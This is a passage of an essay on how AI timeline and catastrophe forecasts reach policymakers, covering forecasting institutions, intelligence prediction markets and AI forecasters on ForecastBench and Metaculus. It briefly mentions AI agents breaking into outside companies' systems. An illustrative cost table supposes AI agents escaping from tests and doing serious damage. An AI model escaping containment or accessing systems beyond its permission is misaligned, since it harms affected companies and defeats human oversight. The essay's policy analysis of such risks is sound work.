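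Moore deserves credit for seeing what was possible, since agreement among chipmakers could not have made chips improve faster than physics and engineering allowed. But chipmakers could work to make his prediction come true, so its success is weaker evidence of foresight than an astronomer's correct prediction of an eclipse.

Forecasts of AGI can work the same way. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may speed its arrival by attracting money and talent, but may also delay it by leading governments to restrict AI. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The AI Futures Project published its November forecast with a call for a pause, so it hopes the forecast will change the outcome.

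In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that there is often a forecast that remains correct even after people react to it. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 60 percent if nobody issues a forecast, and falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point of risk that a health agency announces, because people take precautions. Announcing 60 percent would lower the real chance to 30 percent and make the forecast badly wrong, but announcing 40 percent would lower it to 40 percent, as forecast.

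A forecast higher than the accurate one would protect people better, however. Announcing 60 percent would reduce the danger further, and announcing 90 percent would reduce it to 15 percent. An agency that wants to save lives therefore has a reason to exaggerate, but people who discover the exaggeration will react less to its next warning. The agency can avoid this dilemma by publishing conditional forecasts, such as a 60 percent chance if people do nothing and a 30 percent chance if they take certain precautions. It then doesn't have to guess how the public will respond, and if precautions avert the disaster, nobody can fairly say the forecast was wrong.

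## When officials act on a forecast

A government that acts on a forecast has to defend its decision to the people it affects. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with betting on a horse race. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore them. People have to obey laws, so officials who restrict their freedom because of a probability must be able to explain how it was estimated, and they depend on the forecaster for that explanation.

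### Who has to justify the number

The argument assumes that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people because of a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download. Businesses that rely on these models would lose money immediately, to prevent a danger they may have good reason to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, so they discuss why forecasts of extinction might be too high but not why they might be too low.

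The usual reply is that a government that does nothing is also relying on a probability. Suppose a ban would cost $10 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The ban is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.4 percent a year. A minister who rejects the ban as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that, even without naming a figure. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, discussed earlier, Metaculus product manager Hickman (2024) prefers to have such beliefs stated as numbers.

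Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that officials can refuse to act without taking a position on how likely the catastrophe is. A jury that thinks a defendant is probably guilty must still acquit if the evidence is too weak, and its verdict doesn't imply that it thinks the defendant is innocent. This is a good answer when the only people at risk are those who chose to be. It is weaker when a company's product might kill people who never agreed to the risk, because they can also demand that their government justify not acting.

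Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay points out that this is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it is unreliable if such forecasts are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

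The demand for justification is strongest for bans and pauses, which place heavy burdens on particular people. It hardly applies to public spending on testing AI, because governments routinely spend money on uncertain benefits and this spending doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept using forecasts of AI milestones to guide less drastic measures, such as preparing for economic disruption.

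*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent investigation and precautions even if there is only a 1 percent chance that the next decade will bring technology humanity might not survive. It doesn't specify which precautions to take, so it supports research far more clearly than a ban. Rules such as compulsory incident reporting fall between research and a ban. They impose a small enough burden for a small probability to justify them, and since AI agents have already broken into outside companies' systems, a government can defend them without mentioning extinction.

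### How warnings of catastrophe reach officials

Most officials never weigh these arguments. The policymakers Nathan and Hyams interviewed in late 2019 and 2020 said legislators had no time to think about the distant future. One interviewee compared legislators to single parents with three jobs, and hoped within a few years to be able to mention existential risk to a general without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". Another said that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" frightened senior leaders and seemed too far-fetched, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead.

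Officials in one department may not know what another department means by a familiar word. An expert on health security explained that when a health ministry asks for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know what that means and what return it will get, and there is no standard answer.

Influence can also come from someone less prominent. One interviewee reported persuading a member of Congress's senior aide, who changed a few words in a directive and so secured a significant sum for research on the ethics of catastrophic risks. The interviewee said the member neither understood the issue nor cared about it. If this self-reported account is right, a forecast can affect policy without convincing the official in charge.

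To study how to warn people about biological disasters that could threaten humanity, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries in 2017. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) reports that the experts had no shared definition of a "global catastrophic biological risk", and that some found the term awkward and hard to translate. The paper recommends talking about pandemics instead.

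They also interviewed people who had warned of nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. The scientists who said that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet met hostility from a hawkish American administration, and critics accused them of giving up their neutrality. The disarmament movement made the public more receptive, and other countries began to see a superpower war as a danger to themselves. Public health experts struggled to interest policymakers in bioterrorism until someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001.

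Schoch-Spana and colleagues advise advocates to present the danger as solvable, to point out benefits that would come even without a catastrophe, and to use moderate scenarios rather than extreme ones. The first two suggestions would help persuade a treasury. The third may make a warning easier to accept, but it leaves out the worst cases, which are the reason for calling the risk catastrophic. The advice comes from experts and advocates, and the researchers did not test whether it changes officials' minds.

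### Numbers in national security

In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, who worked on the assessment, had meant odds of about three to one against. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman 2018) quotes an account that in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

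American intelligence agencies have preferred to state probabilities in words, partly because they fear that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested these concerns in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 national security officials, mostly American officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public.

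In one experiment, participants rated their support for actions such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that there was a 65 percent chance. Among 199 officials, average support for the raid on a seven-point scale was 5.33 for those who read "likely" and 4.52 for those who read the percentage. Support for waiting for more information was higher in the percentage group, at 4.11 compared with 3.14.

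These results contradict the fear that numbers make officials reckless, but they are weaker evidence that numbers make them cautious. The other group was 208 officials who considered three kinds of action. Numbers lowered their average support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

The translation from words to numbers may also have affected the results. For the risk of harming civilians, the researchers replaced "unlikely" with 35 percent, but a review they cite found that people usually take the word to mean about 16 percent. Officials who saw the number may therefore have been considering a more dangerous raid than those who saw the word. The researchers showed participants a scale of the seven phrases they used, which may have reduced the difference.

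In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves, such as the probability that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who had to use numbers scored 14 percent worse than those who chose from the seven phrases, or 6 to 11 percent worse under other ways of converting the phrases to numbers. Those who used numbers gave more extreme answers than their knowledge justified. Among officials who scored better than the median, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

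Training may correct this overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

We can't learn much about very small risks from either experiment in the 2017 study. The lowest of the seven phrases, "remote", covered everything from 0 to 14 percent, which would have included both the superforecasters' 2 percent and the AI experts' 12 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Officials may also have an unusual sense of which probabilities are high. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

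### Accurate forecasts that analysts ignored

From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, such as $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon. A price of 60 cents means the traders together think the chance is about 60 percent. The agencies used points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than those in ordinary intelligence reports.

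Hardly any analysts used the market's forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one insider's estimate that the market appeared in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it ran. Polling of the kind the Good Judgment Project used did even better than the market, but none of the people interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to put forecasts from it into a finished report.

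They asked 25 national security professionals about the reasons:

| Obstacle | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

No office was responsible for putting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took on the prediction market but then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped create it. IARPA decided that its task was to develop methods, not to run them permanently, and funding ended in 2020.

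Analysts also had little reason to cite the market. It gave junior and senior analysts' opinions the same standing, and it recorded who had been wrong. One analyst had assumed that the participants were bored colleagues without "an actual job".

Some interviewees thought the forecasts didn't matter to decisions. One argued that most important choices do not depend on whether a chance is 20 or 40 percent. The 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound may be an example. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60 percent and other analysts put it at 40. President Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" and approved the raid, which might have been worth attempting at either figure. But the difference between two estimates matters when action is worthwhile at one and not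 at the other, as is often the case with catastrophic risk.

Surprisingly few people mentioned transparency, given how much Narayanan and Kapoor care about explanation. But when Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a crowd forecast, most answers concerned how the organisers had produced it. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. Missing explanations may not have kept the forecasts out of reports, but they could have limited the influence of those that were included.

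The percentages are rough because the researchers got them mainly by asking how to make future programmes last and then sorting the answers into causes. Many interviewees also already had links to forecasting projects. Still, the history shows that a good track record does not guarantee that officials will pay attention to forecasts.

Many interviewees wanted a powerful official to demand the forecasts. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to cite them and explain any disagreement, though others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Even a reluctant explanation would have been useful, because it would have created a record of who was right when analysts and the crowd disagreed.

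### From a date to a decision

Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials also underuse forecasts because they can't tell from a probability alone what their actions would change. A county might face a 20 percent chance of a drought it can't prevent and a 2 percent chance of a dam failure, which cheap repairs would cut to 1 percent. The county should probably spend its money on the dam. The researchers recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different investments or diplomatic agreements.

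Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that this is harder for AI than for other risks because AI lacks an equally clear baseline. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody intervenes, and climate scientists can project emissions without climate policies, but AI companies try to make their products controllable even without regulation. Forecasters can still compare two specific policies without knowing what would happen if nobody did anything, so the reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless.

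Suppose a government is considering setting up an agency to check that AI companies test their strongest models in sealed facilities. The agency would cost $200 million a year and take nine months to set up.

The government starts with an estimate of when AI will be able to do month-long tasks. According to METR's November figures, AI had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people 27 hours, and that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 160 hours, which is 2.6 doublings, or about nine months, away. If the trend continues, AI will reach month-long tasks in late August 2027.

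That date alone does not say whether to create the inspectorate. The government therefore asks forecasters for the yearly chance that AI agents will escape from a test and do serious damage, with and without inspections. These answers are invented, and the average damage is $20 billion:

| Longest tasks AI can do | Chance without inspections | Chance with inspections | Expected loss prevented per year |
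|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a month | 1% | 0.4% | $120 million |
| A month or more | 10% | 4% | $1.2 billion |

Inspections cost more than they save until AI can do month-long tasks (160 working hours), and then they save six times their cost. The government should therefore have inspectors at work when AI reaches that level. Setting up inspections takes nine months, during which the length of tasks AI can do doubles 2.5 times, so the government has to start when AI can do tasks of about 28 hours (160/2^2.5). AI has almost reached that point already. If task length doubled only every seven months, the government could wait until AI could do tasks of about 66 hours.

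The government can now publish a rule that it will start hiring when METR reports 28 hours at 50 percent success on its current tasks, begin inspections at 160 hours, and reconsider the plan if AI has not reached 160 hours by the end of 2028. Anyone can check whether AI has reached these levels. The 10 and 4 percent figures are harder to check, and the government would still have to explain them to the companies that bear the cost.

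Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers like these for reassessing plans but warn against automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests expected to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. The researchers think thresholds are hard to set in advance and that people will dispute what crossing one means. A government could allow for this by requiring a minister to decide how to respond within a month of the trigger and publish the reasons. The minister could then reject a misleading test but would have to justify ignoring a good one publicly.

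Governments should use different evidence for different policies. They should base security measures on what AI can do before companies release it, but they can base help for workers on actual job losses. Retraining and benefit systems take years to build, however, so that work needs to start before the losses appear.

### Scenarios and probabilities

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to treat AI timelines mainly as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government could likewise ask what it would need if AGI arrived in 2030 or in 2050, and start with measures that would help in both cases, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems.

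*War and Chance*, a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, argues for using probabilities directly, because analysts can estimate them coherently even in foreign policy and sound decisions sometimes require them. Friedman and colleagues give the example of General Stanley McChrystal, who asked for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009 and said this offered "the best prospect for success". The best available chance may still be too small to justify sending more soldiers, and McChrystal's report did not directly address whether this one was large enough.

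A government may need a forecast of when AGI will arrive to decide whether an expensive preparation is worthwhile. Suppose a team of evaluators costs $100 million and saves $150 million no matter when AGI arrives. The government can justify hiring them without a forecast. Now suppose a crash programme costs $1 billion and saves $5 billion, but only if AGI arrives before 2030. The programme is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 20 percent, and scenario planning cannot determine whether it is.

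Forecasters disagree about how soon AGI is likely to arrive. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which would easily justify the programme. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had implied in the spring only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, under a different definition, and that forecast would probably not justify it. Hickman sees probabilities as a complement to scenario planning, which seems right. Scenarios help a government find out what it could do, but for the most expensive options it still has to decide which forecast to believe.

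### Washington in the autumn of 2026

Politics also affects how leaders respond to forecasts. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

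In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House said six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

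Trump went from dismissing the danger to saying that it needed managing, but his position on binding rules changed less, and the companies' commitments remained voluntary. His administration may therefore be more receptive to a forecast that supports voluntary audits than to an equally well-founded one that supports a pause.

The dates give little support to the idea that forecasters caused the change. On 10 November, when the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates sharply earlier, Trump had already signed the commitments and announced the task force. Earlier warnings could have influenced him, but so could the AI break-ins that companies disclosed over the summer, competition with China or the approaching midterm elections. The order of events doesn't show which of these mattered.

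The administration has also made forecasts harder to discuss. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On the day of Trump's remarks to foreign leaders, the military news site Defense One reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Under the order, agencies are to use almost the same term for AI that already exists.

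## Institutions that exist for forecasting technological risk, and those that are missing

An official who is ready to act on a forecast still depends on many other people's work. Someone has to collect public data, and someone has to see the evidence that companies or governments keep private. Forecasters then turn this evidence into a probability. Other people need to check the forecast, score it against events and deliver it to someone who has to respond. This table shows who does each job for the American budget, for asteroids and for AI:

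| Job | US budget | Asteroids | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Government statistical agencies | Observatories, through the Minor Planet Center | Mainly Epoch AI and METR |
| Seeing private evidence | The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which has a legal right to departments' data | Hardly necessary, since anyone can observe the sky | METR, other evaluators and government institutes, as far as companies allow |
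| Making forecasts | CBO, the White House and private economists | NASA, the European Space Agency and NEODyS | The Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus, the AI Futures Project and others |
| Checking forecasts | Rival forecasters and CBO's outside advisers | The three centres compare results | Mostly volunteers |
| Scoring forecasts | CBO reviews its own errors | Later observations settle most cases | The forecasters themselves and writers such as Todd |
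| Delivering forecasts to someone who has to respond | Congress enforces its budget rules largely with CBO's estimates | A warning network notifies governments | Nobody has to respond |

Astronomers and space agencies agreed on thresholds for responding to asteroids before they needed them. An international network notifies governments when an object more than 10 metres wide has over a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. If the object is wider than 50 metres and might hit within 50 years, a group of space agencies starts considering missions to deflect it. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed both thresholds in January 2025, so the agencies were already discussing it when its estimated chance of impact peaked.

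AI has no such arrangement. The UN's scientific panel on AI reports to governments, but none has promised to act on its findings.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had its own office for assessing new technology. In the 1960s, members complained that they had to take the executive branch's technical claims on trust. Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees often got expert advice from the same scientists who would spend the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early indications of technology's likely benefits and harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Democrats controlled Congress at the time and the president was a Republican, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*.

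*Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the law that created the office as uneasily combining early warning with independent technical advice. Members of Congress kept close control of both through a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. According to CSRL's *What is the OTA?*, any committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board and the office's director could also start one.

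At first, many Republicans saw the office as a tool of the board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy. It gradually earned a reputation for neutrality, partly by setting out policy options without recommending any. It also put people with opposing interests on each study's advisory panel. The board decided whether to release a report but did not have to endorse its conclusions.

This arrangement helped the office withstand pressure. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, judged a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles too unlikely to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it and kept it in print.

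Much of the US Office of Technology Assessment's work on catastrophic risk consisted of conditional forecasts. In 1993 it estimated that an aircraft releasing 100 kilograms of anthrax spores over Washington on a clear, calm night could kill between one and three million people. It did not say how likely such an attack was, so officials could use the estimate to plan hospitals and vaccine stocks but not to decide how much to spend on this threat compared with others.

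Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising smaller government. The next year, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year and had produced about 750 reports and papers. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably pick up "a lot of [its] duties". Amo Houghton, a Republican on the office's board, led the effort to save it.

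The Congressional Research Service lists several complaints besides cost. Critics said that the office's studies took too long for legislators to use, that some were biased, that it served a narrow group in Congress, and that it duplicated other agencies' work. The complaint about speed was fair, because a full assessment often took more than a year. The charge of bias is harder to judge, since other members praised the same reports as balanced. The board seems to have persuaded the members who served on it, but most of those who voted on the budget had never done so.

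The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later took over part of the work. It published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year. The 750 figure includes short papers and workshop records, so it isn't directly comparable with the GAO's 16, but no one took over most of the duties for more than two decades. In 2019 the GAO opened a larger science office, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140.

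Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office simply by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

### A catastrophe forecast required by law

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to civilisation and human survival. Their report had to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, and separate estimates of the likelihood and harm of the worst dangers. The act also required the government to write plans for keeping people alive after a catastrophe.

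The department gave the assessment to a federally funded research centre at RAND, and Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues published it in 2024. They covered AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, unstable ecosystems, unstable societies and reduced human capability. This let them compare a war that kills people quickly with climate change that does damage over decades.

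The act solves two of the Office of Technology Assessment's problems. Officials don't have to wait for a committee to ask about extinction, and the planning requirement means that someone has to use the assessment. But the act requires a new report only every ten years, which is enough for supervolcanoes, whose danger hardly changes from one century to the next, and too slow for AI. The 2024 assessment came out before the break-ins by AI agents and the faster AI progress of 2026, and the next one is not due until the 2030s.

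### The end of Global Trends

American intelligence agencies also used to publish *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast that began in 1997. A new edition came out every four or five years and covered the next 15 to 20 years. According to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, earlier editions identified the possibility of a global pandemic and of more international migration.

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the *Global Trends* series. The *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence states that reviewers found that the draft 2025 edition broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials instead told *The New York Times* that the draft's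 warnings about climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels. The government did not publish the draft, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

The same fact sheet describes an order for IARPA, the intelligence research agency, to focus on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. IARPA funded the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters.

The agencies still publish a yearly threat assessment. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a section on AI but concentrates on threats during the next year. The director of national intelligence has led the president's AI task force since October 2026. Fourteen months before that, ODNI closed the group whose job was to look decades ahead.

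Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence analysts are learning from firings and cancelled security clearances to keep quiet. If so, readers will trust the remaining assessments less when they suspect that analysts left out unwelcome findings. The Strategic Futures Group, which produced *Global Trends*, was also easier to abolish than the Office of Technology Assessment, because one official could close it, while closing the congressional office took a vote in both chambers.

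### Who forecasts AI now

Private organisations do most of the forecasting of AI progress and its dangers:

| Body | Main funding | Private evidence | Main output | Official standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Philanthropy | Little | Expert surveys, tournaments and a test of AI forecasters | None |
| Metaculus | Grants and sales of forecasting services | Little | Public probabilities and forecasting contests | None |
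| Epoch AI | Philanthropy and paid research | Little | Data on computing power, AI models and benchmarks | None |
| METR | Philanthropy, plus free use of companies' models | Extensive at Anthropic, by permission | Time horizons and reviews of companies' risk reports | None |
| AI Futures Project | Philanthropy | Little | Timeline models and scenarios | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Some models before release, by agreement | Safety tests and research | Part of the science department |
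| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government | Some models before release, by agreement | Tests and voluntary standards | Part of the Commerce Department |

The organisations that specialise in forecasting have little access to the companies' evidence. METR has more access, but Anthropic can withdraw it. The two government institutes have official standing, but their main job is testing models, and ministers control their budgets. None of the seven organisations has both a legal right to the evidence and protection from the companies and politicians its forecasts might embarrass.

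Companies' private evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research would be especially valuable to forecasters. Sarma and colleagues explain that companies are slow to provide it because publishing alone may help a company's competitors and attract regulators, so each has a reason to wait for the others. They suggest that companies agree on common measurements, with the government's help if necessary. If all the leading companies had to report the same figures on the same day, reporting would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, though they might still reveal secrets to foreign rivals.

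METR, which measures AI capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts, have shown what two such institutions can achieve together. In a small study around the time of GPT-5's release in August 2025, they asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. METR reports that the medians rose to 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters, so this one test result would close most of the gap between the groups.

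A month-long research test would not settle the disagreement about harm. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18 percent, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that AI progress had accelerated threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained. There were only 18 participants, so these medians could easily change in a larger study. Still, an official could learn from them that the test is worth paying for, and that it won't show how dangerous acceleration would be.

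### Proposals for new institutions

Sarma and colleagues propose dividing the permanent work of checking AI forecasts among universities, charities, governments and international partnerships. This would protect the work from the kind of decision that ended *Global Trends*, since no single official could close every team. But several small teams would have less influence than one official body, and a minister could choose whichever team gave the most convenient answer.

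They also want more frequent monitoring than any government now provides. Annual reports are too slow if very powerful AI might arrive in the late 2020s, so they recommend tracking many indicators continuously, as financial firms do. Evaluators would have to keep replacing their tests, because AI often masters the leading benchmarks within two years of their release. Some tests could add new questions every month, and evaluators could keep others secret so that companies could not train models on them. They name IARPA as one possible funder, though it would first need permission to look further ahead again.

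A more ambitious idea is an intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risks, modelled partly on the IPCC. In one version, volunteer experts would review research on dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI in five-year cycles. They would not have to reach consensus, and their reports would include outcomes that most experts consider unlikely. Each member country would have one delegate. Policy recommendations would need the support of 90 percent of delegates, and scientific findings would need a smaller share.

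The panel could compare dangers that separate bodies now study and examine how those dangers interact, for example whether AI makes engineered pandemics more likely. Under the voting rule, no single country could block a recommendation, but any 20 of the 195 members could.

Critics of an international panel on catastrophic risk worry that it would make the subject as politically divisive as climate change. Many voters resent international experts, and a politician could campaign against the panel instead of addressing its findings. Supporters reply that the IPCC did not cause the division over climate and that even many opponents of climate policy accept its basic findings. They may be right about the IPCC, but the United States has already voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel. A new panel that covered AI would probably face the same opposition, and national bodies would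 be easier to defend in Washington.

Slow reporting is a bigger problem for AI than for the other dangers. A panel that spends five years on a report can describe nuclear winter well, because the physics will not have changed, but its AI chapter could describe systems that nobody uses any more. The panel could deal with this by publishing short updates between reports, as the UN's AI panel did after the Hugging Face incident.

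Official status can also make a weak estimate look strong. If a panel's average were published under the name of a government or the UN, people would soon cite it in speeches and lawsuits without mentioning that the panel's members disagreed. Besides publishing each member's estimate, the panel could issue official forecasts only on questions whose answers will be known within a few years.

None of these proposals requires anyone to respond to a forecast, but governments already require responses to expert advice in other fields. Britain's Climate Change Act requires ministers to respond in Parliament to an independent committee's annual reports. In the United States, the transportation secretary has 90 days to reply to safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board. Both governments can reject the advice, but they must give their reasons publicly. A similar rule for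 AI would cost very little and would work with any of the proposed bodies.

### AI systems as forecasters

Expert panels and teams of superforecasters are slow and expensive. AI systems can forecast in minutes, so they might do part of the work if they are accurate enough. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best systems would score about 31 on a Metaculus scale on which top professionals scored 36, and expected the systems to catch up soon.

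The Forecasting Research Institute responded with results from ForecastBench, its continuing test of AI forecasters. According to Epoch AI, the test combines "dataset" questions, generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and stock prices, with "market" questions from forecasting and betting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reports that in an earlier round, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters still had a modest lead.

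By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind scored too close to superforecasters for the test to distinguish them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Five months earlier, the median forecast for when AI would beat superforecasters on the test was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Although these forecasts were about beating superforecasters rather than matching them, AI came close sooner than any of the groups seems to have expected.

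Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts all came from July 2024 and that the researchers compared them statistically with AI forecasts on later questions. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating are among their main advantages. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

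A second objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions they can see the current price, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared 527 entrants with those prices. Of the entrants with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price. About 26 of 527 entrants would pass a one-in-twenty test by luck alone, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests, and after that correction no entrant reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. The objection therefore applies to people too, since ForecastBench has not shown that the superforecasters know more than the market either.

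Some researchers have claimed that AI matches human forecasters, based on tests with questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* is sceptical of these results because an AI system that searches the web may find a page written after the event. Contests about future events avoid this problem.

Metaculus runs such contests, and they avoid most of Good Judgment's objections. Its professionals answer the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time, and they can see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hides those forecasts from the AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average difference between a team of the ten best AI systems and a team of ten professionals:

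| Contest | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 50 percent, the AI team would score −20.03 by giving it 41 percent and −0.26 by giving it 49.9 percent. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better.

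When Good Judgment replied to the institute in July, it cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had won "by a large margin". The spring and summer results have made that argument out of date. Metaculus published its spring analysis in September under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus tournament that was still under way. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches but thinks nobody can easily dismiss AI forecasters any more.

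Individually, the best human forecasters still outperform AI systems. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. Adding more AI systems to the team made its forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A government that wanted good AI forecasts would have to choose systems by their track records, as the Good Judgment Project did with people.

### Why short questions do not settle long ones

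Metaculus's contest questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, resolve within months. AI systems have earned trust on questions like these. But in Tetlock's early research, human experts' accuracy fell towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead, and today's AI systems are too new for anyone to know whether they stay accurate further out.

More computing power can't remove this delay, but researchers might get around it by training a model only on text from before 2010 and scoring its forecasts for 2020. This would test the model on ordinary long-range questions, such as those about populations or energy prices, but not on the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

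Officials mostly need conditional forecasts, but Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems have probably improved since, and the institute is working on a new test.

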